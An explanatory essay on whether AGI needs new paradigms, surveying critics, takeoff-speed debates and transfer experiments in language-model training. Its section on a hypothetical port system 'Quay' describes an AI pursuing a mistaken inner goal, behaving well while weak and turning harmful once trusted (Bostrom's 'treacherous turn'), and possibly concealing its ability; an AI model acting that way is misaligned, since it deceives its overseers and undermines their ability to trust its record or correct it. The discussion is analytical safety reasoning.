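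Yann LeCun, who helped to invent the networks behind modern computer vision, left Meta to found the company AMI. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk in Seoul that October, gives the main evidence for this view, which is that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a new task without training.

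The teenager has also spent some sixteen years watching the world, and LeCun argues that even a four-year-old has taken in more of it than the biggest chatbot has from text. He doubts that simply training the same kind of model on video would solve this, because most of the real world is much less predictable than language. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible next frame of a video. A robot would be evidence against LeCun's claim if it ran on an ordinary language model, with no separately designed world model, and learned unfamiliar physical jobs about as fast as a person.

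LeCun agrees with Goertzel about language models but not about general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that people aren't general either. They say people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution and can't see how much lies outside that range. They would drop the term AGI and measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Elon Musk and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis have objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited amounts of these.

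Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the main thing missing is continual learning. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. If developers train it further on something new, they can damage what it learned before, because the same parameters store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old data in with the new, but as *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out, an agent in the real world has to learn from events as they happen, without storing its whole past and periodically retraining on it.

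Sutton left another startup in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him as saying that deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". In his proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), an agent picks out features of its surroundings, sets itself the problem of controlling each one, learns a skill that does so, and then plans with those skills instead of single movements. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, a Chinese interview (金, 2026), Sutton compares this to a baby that examines a toy until it stops learning anything and then moves on to something else. He says no AI can do that. No one can build OaK yet, and Sutton told a Shanghai audience that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

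Sutton isn't entirely consistent about how deep the problem goes. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from continual backprop, a variant of the usual training method. If that works, continual learning may be one more improvement to the usual method. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, by contrast, expects AGI to need a different learning algorithm altogether.

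Models can already partly get around the problem by writing notes and rereading them. If a model with fixed parameters and a growing file of notes kept improving at a job for a year, as a new employee does, that would seriously weaken Sutton's claim. A few days of improvement would prove little, since the notes might not have become unmanageable yet.

Chollet's candidate is learning efficiency. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a related complaint, that the pursuit of ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skills and general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that a reasoning model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge of the domain, whereas a person's is not. (Kilov's evidence about neurologists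 who do badly on heart cases suggests that the contrast is too sharp.)

Chollet and colleagues also specified in advance what would close the gap they measure. They built small video games with no instructions and tested whether a system playing them for the first time could win in as few actions as people need. Their foundation expected machines to keep falling short of people on this test. In September 2026, about five months after the paper, GPT-6 Astra met the standard, using fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as expected and brought an AGI forecast forward.

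This is the clearest case so far of AI gaining an ability it had lacked. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which is partly why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. Counting actions also leaves out prior experience, which Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes into account. Astra learned each game efficiently after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

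Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. ARC Prize found that Astra built something like such a model while playing. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The finding supports the claim that such models are useful. But if Astra learned to build them through ordinary training, the finding also counts against the idea that engineers must design the symbolic machinery themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra learned this way, because the company has disclosed little about how it works, as Marcus complains.

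Marcus now thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. One test is a bet about ten tasks that he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. When Astra came out, a few days before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

### Which missing abilities have appeared

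Some claims that AI needs a new approach are now old enough to check. The table covers abilities that critics have named since 2015.

| Ability | Who named it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex language from a system that learns its own representations | Goertzel, 2015 | Appeared |
| Long chains of reasoning | Goertzel, 2023 | Appeared, with the help of reinforcement learning |
| Learning an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people | Chollet | Appeared, in small turn-based games |
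| World models | LeCun, Marcus | Partial: good in some games, weak in the physical world |
| Original work | Goertzel, 2023 | Partial: new proofs, but poor results in open-ended research |
| Reliability | Marcus | Partial: errors are fewer but still common |
| Continual learning | Sutton | Missing, with notes as a substitute |
| Choosing one's own problems | Sutton | Mostly missing: people still set the main goals |
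| Quick learning of physical skills | LeCun | Missing |

In 2015, Goertzel wrote that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a purely "emergentist" system, one whose higher abilities arise from simple learning processes. He repeated the sentence in a 2023 paper but acknowledged that part of it "is not true anymore". He also called language models' common-sense reasoning about ethics "surprisingly competent", although common sense was the obstacle that Dreyfus and Mitchell had stressed. He listed limited multi-step reasoning among the models' weaknesses, but that is no longer accurate either.

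Reliability is harder to judge. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's hallucination rate on one test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. An employer would consider a person who guessed that often too unreliable to keep. Some other companies' models guess far less often, so language models don't all share this fault to the same degree.

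Some critics have understated how much has changed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. But Astra's performance in unfamiliar games is progress on generalisation and on at least one kind of data efficiency.

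The three abilities that have fully appeared involve symbols or simple screens, and computers can automatically score two of them. The missing ones involve bodies, long periods of time, or goals that nobody has defined. A critic's claim that some ability needs a new approach therefore deserves less confidence if developers can collect plenty of examples of the ability and score it automatically than if they can't. LeCun, Marcus and *ARC-AGI-3* say something close to this when they accept that language models do well at mathematics and code.

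Defenders of the view can also argue that the abilities that did appear partly support it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that larger language models alone never learned to solve Chollet's original puzzles, and reports that models without extra reasoning still did poorly on them in March 2026. Progress came only when developers got models to reason at length before answering. On this account, the sceptics were right that scaling up prediction was not enough, and developers also needed a new idea.

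But the new idea was an addition to language models, and the companies already building them adopted it within a few years. That looks more like an incremental step than a fresh start. It also fits badly with Goertzel's 2023 conclusion that incremental improvement could not take language models much further, even with more training and added tools. Goertzel excluded systems in which a language model is one component among several and neither does most of the system's work nor coordinates the other components. He also excluded future models with "radically novel" elements, such as a different learning algorithm. Unless OpenAI has built something of either kind without announcing it, Astra belongs to the category his conclusion covered. Astra may still fall short of AGI, but systems in that category have improved a great deal since 2023.

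### The AI effect

People who work on AI often complain that critics keep changing the test for intelligence. Once a machine can do something, observers stop seeing that ability as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. The joke that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet is usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

Chess, the standard example, was once a model of human intellect. Goldfeder and colleagues now write that playing far better than Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, "is not difficult from a computational perspective". They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The goal of Chollet's tests also changes. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", which requires new versions of the test as AI improves.

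People sometimes have a good reason to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence after a machine masters it, because the way the machine solved it taught them something about the task. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that playing chess at the highest level might need broad intelligence. Deep Blue did it by searching enormous numbers of positions with an evaluation that experts had tuned for chess. This method was no help in holding a conversation or diagnosing an illness, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a bad test. The AI effect therefore doesn't establish that critics are just shifting their standards, or that general intelligence consists only of the tasks machines have been mastering.

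The same reasoning can count against the critics. They have much less reason to discount a machine's success at a task when the method it used also works on many other tasks. Language models learned translation, arithmetic and programming from one training process, and dismissing each skill as "just" translation or "just" programming ignores that shared origin.

A long run of failed predictions should lower confidence in the next one, though it can't refute it. Suppose critics have named ten abilities that only a general intelligence could have, and machines have since acquired eight of them through ordinary improvements. The last two could still be different in kind, but the critics were wrong about the first eight, so anyone relying on their judgement needs a new reason to trust it about the ninth. Critics can avoid this problem by committing themselves beforehand, as Marcus did with the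 ten tasks and Chollet's foundation did with its count of actions.

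## The view that AGI could arrive suddenly and look like a narrow system

Even if general intelligence is different in kind from narrow competence, developers might create it by accident while working on a narrow system. The ability that narrow systems lack could appear all at once during routine development, and the developers could keep treating the system as an improved version of their previous product. This view needs one argument that the ability could appear suddenly and another that developers could fail to recognize it.

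### A threshold like Turing-completeness

Some abilities in computer science are all or nothing. A programming language is Turing-complete if programs written in it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. If a language can only repeat a step a number of times fixed in advance, its programs can multiply numbers and sort lists, but they can't do some other computations, and none of them can run every other program in the language. Adding an instruction to repeat a step until some condition holds makes the language Turing-complete.

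In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), the LessWrong writer Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that one that falls just short is far weaker than one that has it. Ruthenis reasons that people understand the world in levels. They think of a mass of traders as a market and a mass of particles as a ball, and the rules for markets and balls look nothing like the rules for traders and particles. Nobody can tell in advance what the next level will be like, so a mind that has to cope with a world larger than itself must be able to model anything. People seem able to do this, at least with pen and paper. If they couldn't, Ruthenis would expect to see octopuses succeed by methods that nobody could follow.

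The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The language with fixed repetitions is not universal, yet it can do almost every calculation needed in practice, so a system just short of universal isn't necessarily much less useful. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110 crosses it with only a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. If the threshold for general intelligence is as low, the neural networks of 1995 may already have passed it.

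Ruthenis replied that a system needs more than a Turing-complete part to be universally capable. It needs a way to build a model of any new environment and an algorithm that can use any such model to pursue a goal. Mathematicians have proved nothing about this higher threshold, so Turing-completeness only illustrates the view. Even if universality is all or nothing, reaching it might not cause a jump in ability. If a system's methods became a little more general every month until they covered everything, the last step might be no bigger than the others.

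Ruthenis expects a jump because of grokking, in which training gradually builds a mechanism inside a network and performance rises sharply once the mechanism is complete. AGI might be an extreme case of this. But Ruthenis also thinks that ability could lag behind the mechanism, as it did in humans, who had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. At first the general part of an AI system might get little computing power and seldom be used, and the system's older learned behaviours might often override it. Its contribution would then be "a rounding error", and the system would behave almost exactly as it had when it was narrow.

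This weak stage might be short. Developers already train models with far more computing power than a minimal AGI might need, so Ruthenis thinks the system could go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. AGI would then arrive very suddenly, but people would have hardly any time to mistake it for a narrow system. If the weak stage were long, people would have plenty of time to make that mistake, but also to discover it.

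### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument that began in 2008 on a blog shared by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in the ability of one AI system. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but they disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

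Yudkowsky's main argument is that an AI able to improve itself would use each improvement to find more. This is mostly about the explosive aftermath of AGI, but it also explains how a weak system could give little warning. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom may split others. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to $k$ further improvements of the same size. The total from one initial improvement is

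$$T=1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is less than 1. At $k=0.5$ the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once $k$ reaches 1, the improvements never stop. An AI with a $k$ of 0.9 could look like a disappointing project, even though a modest change would transform it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has in mind, until it gets access to many more computers.

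Yudkowsky also made an argument about the first AGI by comparing chimpanzees and people. The two have similar genes and brain anatomy, but only people have built cities and rockets. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He admitted that the difference could be the sum of many changes, since the two lineages had millions of years to diverge, and that the comparison might not apply at all to AI built by programmers.

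Yudkowsky held that an AI's rise could take two years, rather than days, and still support his argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A project that everyone thought was narrow would need less secrecy.

### Byrnes's overlooked algorithm

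Steven Byrnes gave a detailed version of the view that AGI could arrive suddenly in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects AGI to need a different learning algorithm from today's. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and that a small team could find. This kind of jump doesn't require an AI to improve itself.

The evidence for such a core is the human brain. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and eight billion people share basically the same design. With it, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours. Byrnes guesses that a computer version could learn to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train one.

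Early versions of the algorithm that Byrnes has in mind might not impress anyone. Language models became useful quickly by imitating what people had written, but this algorithm would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. It would attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models couldn't. Until then, researchers would use it for toy demonstrations and unglamorous niche jobs, perhaps some of them in robotics. Most of the work would go into making the algorithm useful at all. After that, Byrnes expects it to need only 0–30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to surpass people in essentially every field. The forecast *AI 2027* also predicts rapid change, but through language models, and assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

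In this scenario, AGI arrives suddenly and out of sight, and its early uses are narrow. Its arrival is not necessarily an accident, because many of the researchers would be looking for a more general learning method.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely stay undiscovered for long. But he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. The suitcase example does show that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for a long time. However, Byrnes also expected language models to remain everyday research aids, comparable to Google, and they have since done much more. If they also help to find the new algorithm, a large AI company is more likely than a small, unnoticed team to find it first.

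A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* also objected that developers could mix the new algorithm with imitation or combine it with a language model, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would add only what language models already do better. Still, AI companies have already combined language models with reinforcement learning, and they would have strong reason to try the same with a promising new algorithm.

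### How a general system could look narrow and harmless

In a hypothetical example, a port company trains a system called Quay to decide where to stack containers and in what order the cranes should move them. Quay could be more general or less safe than the company thinks, for three reasons.

One reason is that the company tests Quay only on port work. The staff measure how many containers it moves in an hour and how long ships wait. They never ask it to plan a hospital's operating lists, and it may have no way to receive the request. Quay's scores would be the same whether or not it could plan them.

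However, a version of Quay trained only on records of cranes and containers would have no information about hospitals, and the experiments on next-word prediction include no case of such narrow data producing broad ability. Quay more plausibly runs on a general-purpose language model that the company has fine-tuned for port work. Much of its broad ability would then be present from the start, even though its screen shows only containers. The company that supplied the model would know this, though the crane operators might not.

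Training might instead produce a planner inside Quay. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed how this could happen in a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for parameters that make a model score well. Sometimes the best parameters may make the model itself run a search, considering possible actions, predicting their results, and picking those that best serve some internal goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a "mesa-optimizer". They compare this to evolution, a search for genes that spread, which produced people who plan to achieve their own goals.

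Inner planners are more likely to develop when situations vary too much for fixed responses. Suppose that Quay practises on thousands of simulated ports, with storms, strikes and broken cranes. A compact planning procedure might then score better than a huge set of rules, though the staff would see only a list of crane movements in either case. Unlike rules about cranes, the planner might also work in a hospital if it had a model of the hospital and a goal. Quay would still need to get that model from somewhere, which is the other half of what Ruthenis requires, so an inner planner alone wouldn't make it an AGI.

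The planner's goal could also differ from the company's. Perhaps in every simulated port, ships left on time whenever the queue of lorries at the gate was short. Training would reward a planner that aimed for short queues just as much as one that aimed for punctual ships. Nobody could tell the two planners apart until they were tried in a port where the goals conflicted.

Good behaviour while Quay is weak may also mislead the company about how Quay will behave later. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a future in which driverless vehicles and robots cause occasional accidents. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. That is true of every system they have seen, because those systems did harm by making mistakes, but it may not be true of a system that is good at pursuing a goal people don't share. Bostrom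 uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI behaving well while it is weak and turning against people once it is strong enough.

Quay's first version sometimes sends two lorries into the same lane. Later versions don't, and after five years without an accident the company lets Quay accept bookings and set prices at all its ports. If Quay's goal is short queues, it can now achieve this by turning lorries away. It had the same goal before, but no way of pursuing it that would harm the company. This failure is milder than the one Bostrom describes, because Quay's good behaviour was never a strategy. A capable system might also conceal some of its ability, which would make its past record an even poorer guide.

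A clean record is evidence that a system has the right goal only if the wrong goal would have made that record less likely. Suppose the company starts 90% confident that Quay has the right goal. If Quay had a 99% chance of a year without accidents whichever goal it had, five accident-free years would leave the company's confidence at 90%. If the wrong goal cut that yearly chance to 70%, five accident-free years would raise it to about 98%. The company would learn more by testing Quay in a simulated port where short queues make ships late.

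None of this requires a sudden jump, since Quay could have become general over ten years. People would also have to be quite incurious to keep mistaking it for a narrow system. GPT-2's developers, for example, were surprised that it could translate, but they discovered this by testing it on tasks outside its training objective.

### Hanson's small innovations

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that tools rarely become powerful through one or two big ideas alone. They also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools in secret, using each tool to improve the others, until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same story about a small AI project.

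The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building more tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

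Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with too little of the work, because they made it easier to edit a sentence but not to think of a good one. If a tool makes a 50% improvement to something that contributes 5% of a team's performance, overall performance rises by only 2.5%. If that part contributes half, performance rises by 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. By this reasoning, the AI tools of 2026 are better candidates for UberTool than Engelbart's were, because they write code and contribute ideas. But several large companies have such tools and sell access to everyone else.

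Hanson also disputed the argument from chimpanzees. He thinks that humans surpassed them because humans could pass on knowledge that had previously died with its owner. Culture gives little benefit until language and other conditions support it, so it can start to grow quickly without any great change in the brain. The threshold is then one that a society crosses, rather than a single mind. AI developers already train their models on what human culture has accumulated, so AI may not have a similar threshold left to cross.

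Hanson accepted that powerful undiscovered insights about how to build a mind could produce a jump. He thought such insights were rare, partly because overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains had also spread more equally each time. Three events are weak evidence, as Hanson admitted, but they give some reason to expect a broad advance by many competitors.

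### Christiano's slightly worse versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the dispute that followed. Christiano argues that before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version that is already worth having. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it, and a Quay that runs a few kinds of business badly should come before one that could run any business.

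Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, whose output has been doubling about every 25 years. He expected output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year over those four years, too fast to overlook, before it reached 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on the right graph and still surprise people, because they may not have that graph. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano says it should, but only a year earlier, and it didn't look like a warning. Yudkowsky added that regulators might keep useful but imperfect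 systems off the market, so the economy might not show their effects in time.

Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unmade for a long time. Companies do try to make AI useful, so he expected them to find such changes early and AI's usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate work on generality would make its progress look at least somewhat different, but he did not think this made gradual progress likely.

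Christiano grants that features nobody is optimising can change very quickly. If a company optimises Quay only for moving containers, general ability is a side effect, much as science was for evolution, and Christiano's argument doesn't show that side effects grow smoothly. His reply is therefore more reassuring about AGI from the leading AI companies, which want general ability, measure it and sell it, than about AGI that nobody is trying to build.

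### A new method that continues the old trend

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) is mainly a reply to people who think that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a breakthrough on the scale of language models. Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the law, if the current paradigm is $a$ years old, the chance that it lasts at least another $s$ years is

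$$P=\frac{a}{a+s}$$

Language models of the present kind are about nine years old. If the chance that a paradigm lasts another t years is its age divided by its age plus t, there is a 50% chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning dates from about 2010, so the same formula gives a 25% chance of a change as large as deep learning within a little over five years. Alexander reaches the same figures and gives a range of three to five years for the 25% chance. These are chances of a new paradigm, not of AGI, and the formula uses no information about AI research except the dates. Alexander thinks it may put the change too late, because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

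He doesn't expect the new paradigm to cause a jump. He expects companies to keep enlarging language models while that works. If it stops working, they will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have, and then progress will continue from where it left off, at about the same rate. This differs from Byrnes's scenario, in which the new algorithm starts well below language models and overtakes them within two years.

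But one of Alexander's points can support Byrnes. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, the network design behind language models, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so they could train a very large version of a new algorithm soon after it appeared. If the algorithm used computing power much better than language models do, the result might be a jump rather than a continuation of earlier progress. Still, the companies would be deliberately betting a lot of money on it, so they would be unlikely to mistake it for a harmless niche product.

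### How the predictions have turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post, scored the predictions from the debate that could already be checked. It compared how much the following fifteen years would have surprised each man's readers.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
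| Will AI come before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Knowledge and computing power | Hanson |
| Does a well-designed AI need knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much of it | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
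| Does progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Depends on the interpretation |

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. Its finding on computing power matters most for the view that AGI could arrive suddenly. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Since then, nearly every major advance has used far more computing power than the last. Byrnes makes a similar bet on a single graphics card. This record gives some reason to doubt it, though it covers only methods people have already found.

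Critics in the comments would have scored several questions differently. One sided with Yudkowsky on the question about sharing, because developers mostly train new models from scratch and two language models can't directly exchange what they have learned. The post had cited image generators that people can merge by averaging their parameters, but the critic thought this was peculiar to such models. Another sided with Hanson on the question about human knowledge, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people. The same commenter thought the table omitted two clear results: Yudkowsky was right to expect very general designs and an early arrival, and Hanson was right to expect huge investments and large projects that sell their output to the world. A third defended Yudkowsky on algorithms by pointing to newer models that matched others ten times their size after much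 less training.

Later events have mostly supported Hanson on these points. AI agents from different developers now exchange instructions in ordinary English, although this is not the same as exchanging skills. The strongest systems come from companies with enormous data centres, and each followed a series of weaker systems that were sold to the public. But in 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems, which shows that it can go far beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

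None of the scored predictions tests the main disagreement, which is about what happens when an AI first becomes fully general or able to improve itself without people. Christiano's prediction is untested too, because world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. Byrnes expects the world to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the jump, so years of steady progress are only weak evidence against that scenario. Steady progress does make it harder for an obscure system to be the first AGI, because the well-known systems it would have to overtake keep getting better.

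## Whether skills learned on narrow tasks carry over to others

Researchers use the term transfer when training on one task improves performance on another. Without it, a program trained to run a port could not also plan a hospital's operating lists. If transfer is strong, a company that keeps improving its system at one job also gives it some of the ability needed for the next. If transfer is weak, somebody has to assemble general ability from specialist systems or design it on purpose. People who expect narrow tools to automate AI research could still be right if transfer is weak, but the tools would need separate training for nearly every research task.

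Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Many of these experiments use mathematics or code because a computer can easily check the answers.

### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at maths had not improved in other domains. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment on one, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only maths problems.

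One copy learned by imitation. It was trained to reproduce, word for word, correct solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Another copy learned by reinforcement. It wrote its own solutions to the same problems and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
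| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two copies improved about equally at competition maths, but imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table.

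Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a "transferability index":

$$TI=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on the maths tests}}$$

An index of 0 means no transfer, and 100 means that scores on the other tests rose by the same percentage as maths scores. The copy trained by reinforcement scored about 80 on other kinds of reasoning and 29 on tasks that need little reasoning. However, percentage gains depend heavily on the starting score. A rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on CoQA is a gain of 182%, while a rise from 69.2 to 70.0 on IFEval is a gain of 1%. The index of 29 would be about 5 without CoQA, and the index of 80 would be about 15 without the planning test. The solid findings are that reinforcement learning on maths did little damage elsewhere and brought useful gains in science and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025)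 similarly found that, after training on maths alone, reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than imitation did, but gains outside maths were limited.

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation is more harmful because it disturbs the model more. They measured how far each kind of training moved the model's internal activity, and on maths questions imitation moved it more than twice as far. On tasks that need little reasoning, the two copies had moved almost equally far (38.2 against 36.9 on their scale), but only the copy trained by imitation had become much worse at them, so distance can't fully explain the harm.

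Whose answers the model imitates may matter more. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained by imitation learned from another model's writing, while the other copy learned from its own. *ROSS* (2026) describes a way of retraining a model selectively on its own earlier attempts at problems. When the researchers retrained a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on its maths attempts in this way, it improved on every coding and instruction-following test they used. A simpler variant that imitated the model's successful attempts did even better on three of these tests. This suggests that skills learned by imitation can also carry over to other tasks, at least when the model imitates its own answers.

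Transfer from code to maths seems weaker. Retraining the same Qwen model on its coding attempts lowered its score on one maths competition by 1.8 points and raised its scores on two others by 1.6 and 2.7. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found the same asymmetry in small models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on maths helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. The paper suggests that training on code brought smaller gains partly because a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, which makes the reward less reliable.

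Some apparent transfer is only a change in how a model formats its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on MATH-500, 500 ordinary maths problems. The score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the original model scored so low largely because its answers weren't in the format the marking program required, which imitation training corrected. The rise from 55% to 65% is better evidence of transfer, because both trained versions used the required format.

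### New skills, or old ones drawn out

If maths practice improves a model's science, it may have taught the model something new or made it better at using what it had already learned from text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, where some islanders always tell the truth and others always lie. The puzzle set contained 36 other kinds of task. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

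| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved maths scores almost as much as training on maths problems did. The logic problems were puzzles about liars and contained no geometry or algebra, so the copy trained on them must have known its geometry and algebra already. Maths training helped logic much less, raising the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised it to 98%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text contained a great deal of maths and very few such puzzles. They didn't vary that original training, so this remains a guess, but *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning environments,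 comes to the same view. It reports strong transfer among maths, code and science, which are common in training text, and very little for abstract logic. It concludes that reinforcement learning in the common subjects mainly draws out and refines knowledge the model already has.

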